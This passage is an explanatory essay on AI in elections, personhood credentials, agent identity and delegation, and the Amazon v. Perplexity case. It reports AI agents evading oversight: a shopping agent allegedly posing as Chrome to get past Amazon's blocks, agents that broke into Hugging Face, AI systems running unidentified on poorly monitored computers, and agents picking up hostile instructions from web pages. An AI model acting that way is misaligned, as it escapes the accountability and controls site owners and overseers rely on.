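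Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another of these companies, said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Out of 100,000 people, that leaves 500 to 2,000 who have a conversation anything like the ones in the experiments. If one in ten of them then switched sides, which is a generous assumption, the candidate would gain 50 to 200 votes and the opponent would lose as many. That could decide only a very close race. The company's totals suggest an even lower rate, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, although some people may have received several.

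The bots also record what each voter cares about. Campaigns may value this information more than the persuasion, though voters have less reason to welcome its collection. North Dakota and California require a campaign to disclose the bot in its first message, but no federal law governs AI in elections. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company that relies on people and so has a business interest in the matter, told NPR that he considers AI texting unethical even with a disclaimer. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) raises a related problem, that a bot may make a promise the campaign doesn't endorse. A candidate can disown a volunteer's mistake, but it is less clear what a voter should make of a promise written in the candidate's own voice by a program that the campaign chose and trained.

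*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) found that many of the ads did not disclose that AI had made them. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that total spending had passed $137 million by 19 October, and that the great majority came from Republican campaigns that showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

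Warnings before the 2026 US midterms were mostly about deception. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quoted an Atlantic report on tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reported a fear that voters would also begin to doubt genuine footage.

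Accounts published after the vote were calmer. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported on a Republican party that had lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The headline is stronger than the evidence, because the party could have lost for many other reasons and might have lost by more without the ads. The experiments also found ads less persuasive than conversations, so even if the ads did fail, that is weak evidence about what chatbots might do.

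Voters asked chatbots about the 2026 election less than forecasts of disruption might suggest. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about the election. Most questions were factual, such as the date of the vote. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that answers about when, where and how to vote were generally right about 92% to 95% of the time, and less often when the question was in Spanish. If each of those roughly 20 million adults had asked one such question, more than a million would have had a wrong answer. Many would have noticed the error or voted anyway, but someone who turns up on the wrong day loses their vote even without a malicious campaign.

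Election officials told researchers they worried most about accuracy and public trust. Bode and Groome draw on a meeting held days before the election, so their account covers officials' preparations more than election day itself.

### Foreign operations and weaker defences

In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were placing almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven made-up journalists, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. The case resembles the forged letters to regulators, except that editors were supposed to check the stories.

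Much of the public evidence about foreign operations comes from reports like this one, which *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) treats as a glimpse of changing tactics. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not what an operation does with an open model on the operators' own computers, so companies may catch fewer operations as operators get better at avoiding detection.

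American election offices also had less help than in earlier years. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that the federal cybersecurity agency no longer provides much of the training and free services it built up after Russia's interference in 2016. He added that many local officials would now refuse the help because they no longer trust the federal government. State and local offices have taken on the work, mostly at their own expense. Norden also thinks election security itself has improved greatly over the past two decades, which fits the distinction between the vote and the activities around it.

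### How much the threat amounts to

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, observe that synthetic content has proved "more or less irrelevant so far", despite early forecasts that it would bring down democracies. They give two reasons to expect small effects on election results. Changing people's votes is very difficult, and when a tool helps one side in an election, the other side adopts it by the next. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that alarm about AI can itself do harm by lowering people's trust in elections and distracting from other harms.

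The case for worry is based on what AI could do in experiments, and it has become stronger since 2025. A campaign could run a million persuasive conversations for less than the cost of a few dozen staff, so a bot might matter even if it does only somewhat better than human canvassers, most of whom have little lasting effect. People in the 2026 persuasion study could hardly tell a persuader who made false claims from one who didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues question whether rival campaigns would cancel out each other's effects. If both parties use the same few models, the companies that build them can influence the contest by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

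The evidence so far favours the sceptics on election results. The measured effects fade, few people will talk to a political bot for long, and the midterms produced no clear case of AI persuasion deciding a race. The sceptics' reasoning is weaker for polls and voter rolls. A rival party can't offset sixteen false respondents in a survey, because it doesn't know they are there. If it answered bulk challenges to voter registrations with its own, it would only double the county's work.

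A campaign could cheaply test whether texts from a bot affect turnout, which is part of the question about persuasion. American states record who voted, but not whom they voted for, so the campaign could have a bot text a random half of its list and compare turnout in the two halves. The companies that sell these bots would benefit from publishing a good result, but according to Santalucia, their clients would rather not say that they use them.

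## Proving online that an account belongs to a person, or an agent to its owner

A polling company needs to know whether each respondent is a person. An online shop may sell to an AI agent, but it needs to know whose money the agent is spending and who is responsible if the order is wrong. People can prove they are human without giving a name, but proof that someone is responsible for an agent has to lead eventually to a particular person or company.

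The people who designed the internet did not build in a way to prove that an account belongs to a person, or an agent to its owner. They let anyone take part without saying who they were, which protected dissidents as well as fraudsters. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that the resulting abuse stayed tolerable partly because it took human labour. Software now does much of that labour. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). The non-human traffic includes search engines and many simpler bots as well as AI agents.

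### Why the older checks no longer work

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that a website sets to keep programs out. CAPTCHAs worked because most people could solve them and programs could not, but AI systems can now solve them too. Even before that, anyone running bots could pay workers a fraction of a cent to solve each puzzle. At half a cent each, solving 20,000 puzzles, one for each email in the campaign against California's heater rules, would cost $100.

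Websites also watch for behaviour that looks automated, such as unusual browser settings. In 2024, Adler and colleagues expected this to catch AI agents at first but to stop working as agents learned to act like ordinary users. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that a company may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the customer has given the agent their password. CAPTCHAs are still a reasonable way to stop crude spam.

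Voice and face checks compare a caller or an applicant with a stored sample, but AI can now imitate voices and faces. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the employee's colleagues. Many services ask for a selfie of the applicant holding a driving licence, but AI tools can produce a realistic picture of almost any face beside almost any card. Fraudsters can also buy genuine photographs of people holding their passports. Document checks also leave a service storing people's names, addresses and dates of birth, even if it only needs to know whether they are real.

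In all these checks, the service sees only data sent over the internet, and a program can now generate that data. Phone numbers, email addresses and bank cards fail because one person can easily get many of them. Charging for accounts has the same drawbacks as charging for public comments.

Adler and colleagues describe these weaknesses but do not measure how often each check fails. A check that misses a sophisticated agent may still stop most simple bots. That may be enough for a small shop, but it is not enough for a close opinion poll, where Westwood's survey agent needed only a few dozen false responses to change who was leading.

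### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and unique person, without revealing which one. Cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and a 2024 paper revived the idea as a response to AI. Its 32 authors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and companies that sell identity technology. The proposal relied on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography. If someone broke the particular mathematics in use, issuers would have to replace their credentials.

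Suppose a state tax office issues the credentials. A resident enrols by showing something that required a real person at some point, such as a passport. The office checks that it has not already given this resident a credential. The resident's phone then creates a long secret number, *s*, and the office signs it digitally without seeing it. The office's records show that the resident has a credential but do not contain *s*.

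Now the resident joins an online forum that wants one account per person. The phone combines *s* with the forum's name, *d*, to calculate a pseudonym, *N* = *H*(*s*, *d*). *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends *N* to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that the phone holds a secret signed by the tax office and that *N* comes from that secret and the forum's name. If the resident tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same *N* and the forum can refuse. A dating site has a different name, so it receives a different *N*. The forum and the dating site can't match the two pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the tax office. The paper does not recommend a particular construction, and others would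 also meet its requirements.

A website could also limit each person to three accounts, or block the *N* of someone who broke its rules so that they couldn't return with a new email address.

Revoking a stolen credential is harder, because the issuer deliberately keeps very little information and may not be able to recognise the credential in use. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials should expire and that holders should regularly prove they still have, for example, the original passport. Shorter expiry periods limit what a thief can do and reduce the data the issuer must keep, but holders must renew more often.

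If the Los Angeles air district had required such a credential, sending 20,000 emails in other people's names would have taken 20,000 credentials. Residents could still have commented under an alias, an option the civil liberties groups wanted to protect. The district would also have needed proof that each commenter lived in the region, which a second credential could have provided without revealing a name. The district still would not have known whether a resident, a chatbot or a lobbyist had written each comment.

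### The EU wallet and World ID

Under a 2024 regulation, every EU member state must offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official documents and can prove a single fact from them, such as that the holder is over 18. Using it is voluntary, and holders can log in to services under pseudonyms. But the regulation doesn't limit each person to one pseudonym per website, so the wallet is not a personhood credential, although a government could build one on top of it.

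A group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the wallet's planned signatures would let different websites recognise the same person. Designers can reduce this risk by giving each wallet a batch of single-use proofs, so that no two websites receive the same one. The issuer could still match the proofs to the person if it cooperated with the websites.

World ID is the closest thing to a personhood credential in wide use. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched it in 2023 and has enrolled millions of people. A camera called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software converts the pattern into a code and compares it with those of people already enrolled. The person can then use a phone to prove enrollment with zero-knowledge proofs, much as in the tax office example.

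Checking that someone is unique is much harder than checking that they match their own passport, because the system has to compare them with everyone already enrolled. If scans of two different people match by mistake once in ten million comparisons, a system with a million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about one new applicant in ten. World ID uses irises because they differ more from person to person than faces do. A tax office avoids the problem by relying on records it already has.

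World ID has had repeated trouble with regulators, partly because it offered cryptocurrency to people who enrolled. Kenya suspended enrolment within two weeks of the launch, Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024, and Brazil's data protection authority banned payments for scans in January 2025. The company behind it says it doesn't keep the images from its scans. Adler and colleagues stress that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics, and they oppose a system in which one issuer gives everyone a single credential.

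### Exclusion, surveillance and rented credentials

Someone without a passport, a smartphone or a fixed address may be unable to get a credential, and these are often the people who most need public services. Adler and colleagues reply that several kinds of issuer could operate side by side, some relying on government documents and others on biometrics or on people vouching for one another. More issuers would let more people get a credential, but each one also weakens the limit of one credential per person. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials and comment five times. That hardly matters on a social network, but it could distort a consultation where officials count the responses.

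The fairest option is for a service to also keep a route open for people without credentials, but bots would use it too, so staff would have to check it by hand. Such checks can work poorly, as when the air district got only five replies from 172 people.

One worry is that a government that issues credentials could learn what people do with them. The mathematics prevents this when the credentials are used as designed, even if the government obtains every website's records. It doesn't stop websites from recognising people in other ways, such as by their browser settings, and few users could tell whether an app really followed the design. Adler and colleagues answer that it may be worse to have no anonymous credentials, because institutions under pressure from bots may then demand legal identity for everything. They point to a 2024 Chinese proposal to tie online activity to people's legal identities.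 I find this reply convincing for services that would otherwise ask for a passport, but much less so for websites that currently ask for nothing.

The hardest problem is that people can lend or sell their personhood credentials, partly because the privacy guarantee prevents the issuer from seeing how a credential is used. A bank, by contrast, notices when someone uses the same card in two countries within an hour. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service sets no limits, with people verifying accounts and then handing them over to bots. Expiry dates help a little, but it matters more that each borrowed credential yields only one account, or a few, on each service.

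How well credentials prevent fake comments depends on how much people charge to lend them. If people lent their credentials for $5 each, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000, which an industry could easily afford. The 7.7 million comments that one student submitted about net neutrality in 2017 would have cost $38.5 million. Credentials would therefore stop cheap fakery on a huge scale, but not a well-funded, medium-sized campaign. They also can't stop someone from lending an account to their own AI agent, which is legitimate for many purposes.

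### One purchase, from the owner to the shop

An agent ID is a record that identifies an AI agent and links it to the person or organization accountable for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, because thousands of copies of the same model may be running at once for different people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the ID could include safety information and link an agent to any helper agents it creates. If one agent caused harm, someone could use its ID to restrict it without shutting down the rest.

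Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy walking boots in size 39, for no more than £80, from a particular shop before midnight. She signs in to the company that manages her account, which logs the time. The company then issues a token, a signed digital message that allows this agent to spend up to £80 of Maria's money at this shop until midnight. OAuth 2.0, the standard people already use to connect apps without sharing passwords, supports simple grants of this kind, and newer extensions allow detailed limits. The log now contains the terms of the grant and the agent's identifier.

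The agent finds the boots and presents the token. It also proves that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the token couldn't use it. The shop checks the signature, the price and the expiry time, then logs the order with the agent's identifier. For this to work, the shop has to recognise the identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one provider's systems, from global ones that outsiders can use. Finally, the payment company checks the amount against the token and logs the transfer.

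If size 41 boots arrive, the shop's log shows whether the agent ordered that size or the shop sent the wrong pair. But the token doesn't specify a size, so if the agent did order a 41, the logs don't show whether Maria asked for it or the agent got it wrong. They also don't show who should pay for the mistake. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) raises the same question about an agent that books a trip over budget. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

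The records are also less reliable when the agent delegates. If Maria's agent asks a second agent to compare prices and a third to place the order, each should receive the same permissions or fewer, and the shop should be able to check the whole chain back to Maria. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but that no standard in use covers longer chains. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) had listed delegated authority among the long-term problems of highly autonomous agents.

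People often just give the agent their password. The shop's log shows that Maria bought the boots, and if she denies it, nobody can tell from the record whether she or the agent placed the order. Companies often do something similar with their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, in effect passwords for programs, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as having an identity of its own. Asking Maria to approve every step would in theory produce a better record, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

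Good records can also reveal a lot about the principal. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An agent's instructions could contain all of this, far more than a search for flights would reveal to a website. Flanagan is most concerned that someone could put together a picture of a person's whole life if different services see the same identifier.

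Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry, run by a third party, that would work something like a licence plate system. It would record which person or company stood behind each agent, but each shop or office would see only a pseudonym made for its own use. A boot seller might check only that the pseudonym exists, while a bank moving a large sum could ask for proof of authorisation. If the agent caused harm, the registry would disclose the person or company's identity through legal process. The plan came out of a workshop of 25 people in August 2026 and could start without new legislation. A later section covers a separate proposal for compulsory registration.

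Unlike a personhood credential, which nobody is supposed to be able to trace to its holder, an agent's pseudonym is useful because somebody can trace it to the agent's owner through the registry. Maria therefore has less privacy when she shops through an agent than when she visits an anonymous forum herself, and a registry that leaked or misused its records would expose a great deal about her.

### NIST's project

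In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how companies should apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out five areas of work:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from human users
- controlling what each agent may do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated access to it
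- logging the agent's actions under its own identity
- tracking the prompts and data that the agent received

The last area matters because an agent can pick up hostile instructions from something it reads, such as a web page. The centre plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to them.

The project covers agents that a company runs within its own systems and, for now, leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a sensible place to begin, since an employer can decide how its own agents log in. But the councils, courts and polling companies in the earlier sections deal with strangers' agents, which they don't control.

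The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk given at a conference in November. One came from Persona (2026), an identity verification company, which argued that the chain has to start with a verified person or organisation, because otherwise everything after the first step "rests on an assumption that may be wrong". Persona sells that verification, but its argument is right, because a log that traces an order back to a fake account is no use to the shop.

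NIST published the main themes of the comments in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still open for comments on a rolling basis. (The centre now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) Ten months after the concept paper, the project is still only planned and no guide is finished. The official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

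Ten months is a short time for a technical standard. The audit trail for stock orders took ten years to go from proposal to first data, even though the SEC could rely on registered brokers.

### Agents that stay hidden

An agent ID helps only when the agent shows it. A criminal can run an agent without one, and Hadfield and colleagues add that an AI system with no human principal might run itself on poorly monitored computers. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to OpenAI, but a careful attacker would leave less evidence. A criminal could also steal a valid ID to make their own agent look legitimate.

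A shop could refuse any agent that has no ID. The owner could then tell the agent to pose as a human customer, and the shop would again have to work out who is human. To prevent this, it would have to ask every visitor for either an agent ID or a personhood credential, so even people who never use agents would have to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this friction and would make the checks stricter only as the stakes rise. The extra burden is small for opening a bank account, where people already prove who they are, but it could be considerable for reading a website or writing to a council.

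Most owners of agents are not criminals, so whether they identify their agents depends largely on whether doing so makes life easier for them. Chan expects organisations that deal with agents to demand IDs, mostly where agents move money or contact real people. Flanagan suggests that services could offer identified agents faster ways to get information and complete transactions. But an ID also makes an agent easy to block. Reyzelman (2026) observes in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who a visitor is doesn't settle whether to let it in. Some shops have a commercial reason to block agents, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product never looks at an advertisement. Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users, refused to have its agent identify itself to Amazon.

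## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when an agent shops

Amazon took Perplexity to court over that refusal. In August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who is using a shopping site when an AI agent shops there, the customer or the company that runs the agent. Rules about trespass, contract and payment all have to apply to a person, and the judges had almost no earlier law on which person they apply to when an agent acts.

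### How Comet shops

Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It comes with an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for walking boots. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular pair. The customer's browser then requests that page from Amazon and displays it, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. Perplexity's servers direct the clicks but exchange no messages with Amazon.

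To Amazon, this looks like a customer browsing. A browser normally identifies itself with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated this afterwards. It also blocked the Assistant for a time. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get back in.

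### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act is a criminal statute from the 1980s, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. To show the loss, Amazon cited the hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet.

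On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She had called the decision close at the hearing. The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon customers' accounts and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Chesney found that the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's.

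She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it caused messages to go out to its users' friends inside Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Chesney treated Amazon like Facebook and Perplexity like Power.

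The comparison is reasonable, but Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that it would let any website expose an AI company to federal liability just by objecting to its agent. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", that completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

The appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes. At the argument in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said the law was "not really built" to consider AI.

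### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August the three judges threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, did not decide the question of permission because he found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers.

The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers individuals and companies but not software, so the Assistant could not be the one who accessed the computer. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

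That left the user and Perplexity. Perplexity was a candidate because "whoever" includes companies, and a company can break into a computer with a tool. Smith used the Supreme Court's definition of access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which is entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its machines did not enter Amazon's. The browser entered them from the user's computer at the user's request, so it was the user who accessed them. Customers may enter their own Amazon accounts, and Amazon had not sued any of them.

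The court decided the case on how the computers were arranged, though commentators mostly quote the line about the tool. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't establish who was using it. Amazon argued that Perplexity was, because its servers chose the steps while the customer had only asked for a product. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a saved address at checkout. That comparison understates what the Assistant does, and Smith did not fully accept it. He noted that the Assistant seemed to do more than an earlier browser extension that had passively collected data from Facebook pages.

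Smith had to explain why *Power Ventures*, a binding precedent, didn't control the result. He wrote that the court in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Finally, if Perplexity were committing a crime, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime for asking a browser to find them something, and Smith doubted that Congress had meant that. This last reason seems the strongest, because it would hold even if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly.

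Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm while the case went on. Its evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, which Smith found too abstract. Amazon cited security risks too, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

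### What the court left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this one point, on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions they left open, including whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon's loss counted, and whether a developer might be liable for its agent under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

They also left open whether a company that controls its agent more closely, or builds it differently, could be the one with access. That question will come up soon, because the agent that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in July 2025 runs on its own virtual computer instead of the user's. If a customer asks it for the same boots from the same account, the machine that contacts Amazon belongs to the AI company. The company might then be liable, even though the customer has done nothing different. Ropes &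 Gray, a firm that advises such companies, tells them to consider carefully where their products contact other people's systems. Developers can follow that advice without making their agents any safer for shops.

There are also older cases on the other side. McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, is a blog post that includes comments by the law professor Eric Goldman. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software and its maker helped, for example by passing their requests through many internet addresses. Goldman thinks courts will now look closely at how much each AI company does for its users, and that past some undefined point the company will become the one that acts. He expects inconsistent results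 and expensive defences.

Amazon's other route is contract. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can work. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the hacking statute, but hiQ later agreed to a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. But hiQ itself had used LinkedIn, while the people who agree to Amazon's terms in order to shop are its customers. If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer is also the obvious one to have broken the terms. Amazon has little reason to punish customers for buying things from it. Wu notes that it may close the accounts of customers who send agents, but that nothing in the court record suggests it has closed any.

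Goldman is uneasy about both outcomes. If websites can ban agents by contract, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without checking its terms. But Amazon had clearly refused Perplexity's agent, and a site needs some way to refuse visitors.

Amazon has since tried the contract route and technical blocks together. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The ruling depended on what those servers did, so the accusation matters a good deal if Amazon can prove it. The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions that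 Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords, although Meta said at the launch that Muse cannot see them.

### Who pays for the wrong boots

Nobody in the litigation had received the wrong goods, but that will be the more common problem. In the previous section, Maria asked for boots in size 39 and received a pair in size 41. Suppose she lives in Ohio, the boots cost $95, and the shop's log shows that her agent ordered a 41.

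American law has had a rule for this since before online shopping was common. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for the states, finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing each step. That definition is broad enough to cover both an automatic checkout page in 1999 and Maria's agent now.

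Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract by dealing with each other, even if no person knew what they did or looked at the terms. A person can also form one with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that the person has reason to know will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The drafters' commentary explains that the lack of human intent at the moment of agreement doesn't matter, because "the requisite intent flows from the programming and use of the machine".

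Maria's agent dealt with the shop's checkout software, so there is a contract for size 41 boots even though no person chose that size. Whether the contract is hers depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". Maria signed in and authorised the agent to spend up to a limit at this shop, and the order was within that limit, so a court would very probably find that she owes the $95.

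Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This works for a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. It fits Maria's case poorly because her software made the mistake, and it is not clear that this counts as an error by the individual. Even if it does, most shops show a confirmation page, and her agent clicked through it.

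That leaves the general law of mistake, which usually helps one mistaken party only if the other knew or should have known of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for size 41 gives the seller no reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent had mixed up two boxes on the form and ordered 39 pairs, and that Maria had given it her password with no spending limit. The bill would be $3,705. Any shop assistant would have asked whether she meant it, but no assistant saw the order.

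Singapore's highest court addressed that difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price to buyers whose own trades were automatic. The exchange cancelled the sales. The court held that it had no right to, because the contracts were valid unless the selling program's author had known, by the time of the trades, that the buyers would be acting under a mistake, and he had not. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the prices. Maria might have to pay for all 39 pairs under the majority's approach, but almost certainly not under the dissenter's. Neither approach binds American courts.

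In practice Maria will send the boots back, and most shops will take them. In Britain she could cancel most online orders within 14 days for any reason. The law of mistake matters mainly for purchases that sellers won't refund, such as cheap plane tickets.

### When the seller's software is wrong

The result changes if the shop's own chatbot caused the error, say by telling Maria's agent that a 41 in this brand fits like a 39. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on this. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline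 to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline had carelessly given wrong information to someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

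The ruling came from a Canadian small claims tribunal, so it sets no precedent, and the sum was tiny. But its reasoning is ordinary, and there is little reason to expect an American court to treat a shop's chatbot differently. Maria would have one extra difficulty, because her agent read the advice and she did not. If the agent is her tool, its reliance on the advice should count as hers.

*Moffatt* helps Maria less against the company that supplied her agent. Air Canada was selling Moffatt the ticket, whereas an agent's supplier sells a general service under terms it wrote itself, which commonly limit its liability for mistakes. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant is "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's directions. The argument that helped it against Amazon would also help it against Maria, since on that view the order for size 41 was hers. She could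 argue that the supplier had been careless in building the agent, a kind of claim that Smith expressly left undecided, but few people would sue over $95.

### How far the "tool" answer stretches

The great advantage of treating agents as tools is that existing law still applies. Contract law needs parties and criminal law needs someone with intent, and if the agent is a tool, there is always a person to look for. A 1999 statute can therefore apply to a 2026 agent without amendment. Treating agents as tools also stops companies from blaming their software, as Air Canada tried to do. Wu adds that the main American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, already treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

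This convenience leaves users with some of the risk. If Maria had given a human personal shopper clear instructions and he had bought something quite different, she might not have been bound by the purchase, unless she had given the shop reason to think he had the authority to make it. If she was not bound, the shop could have claimed against the shopper. An AI agent treated as a tool has no authority to exceed and no money, so Maria has to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier.

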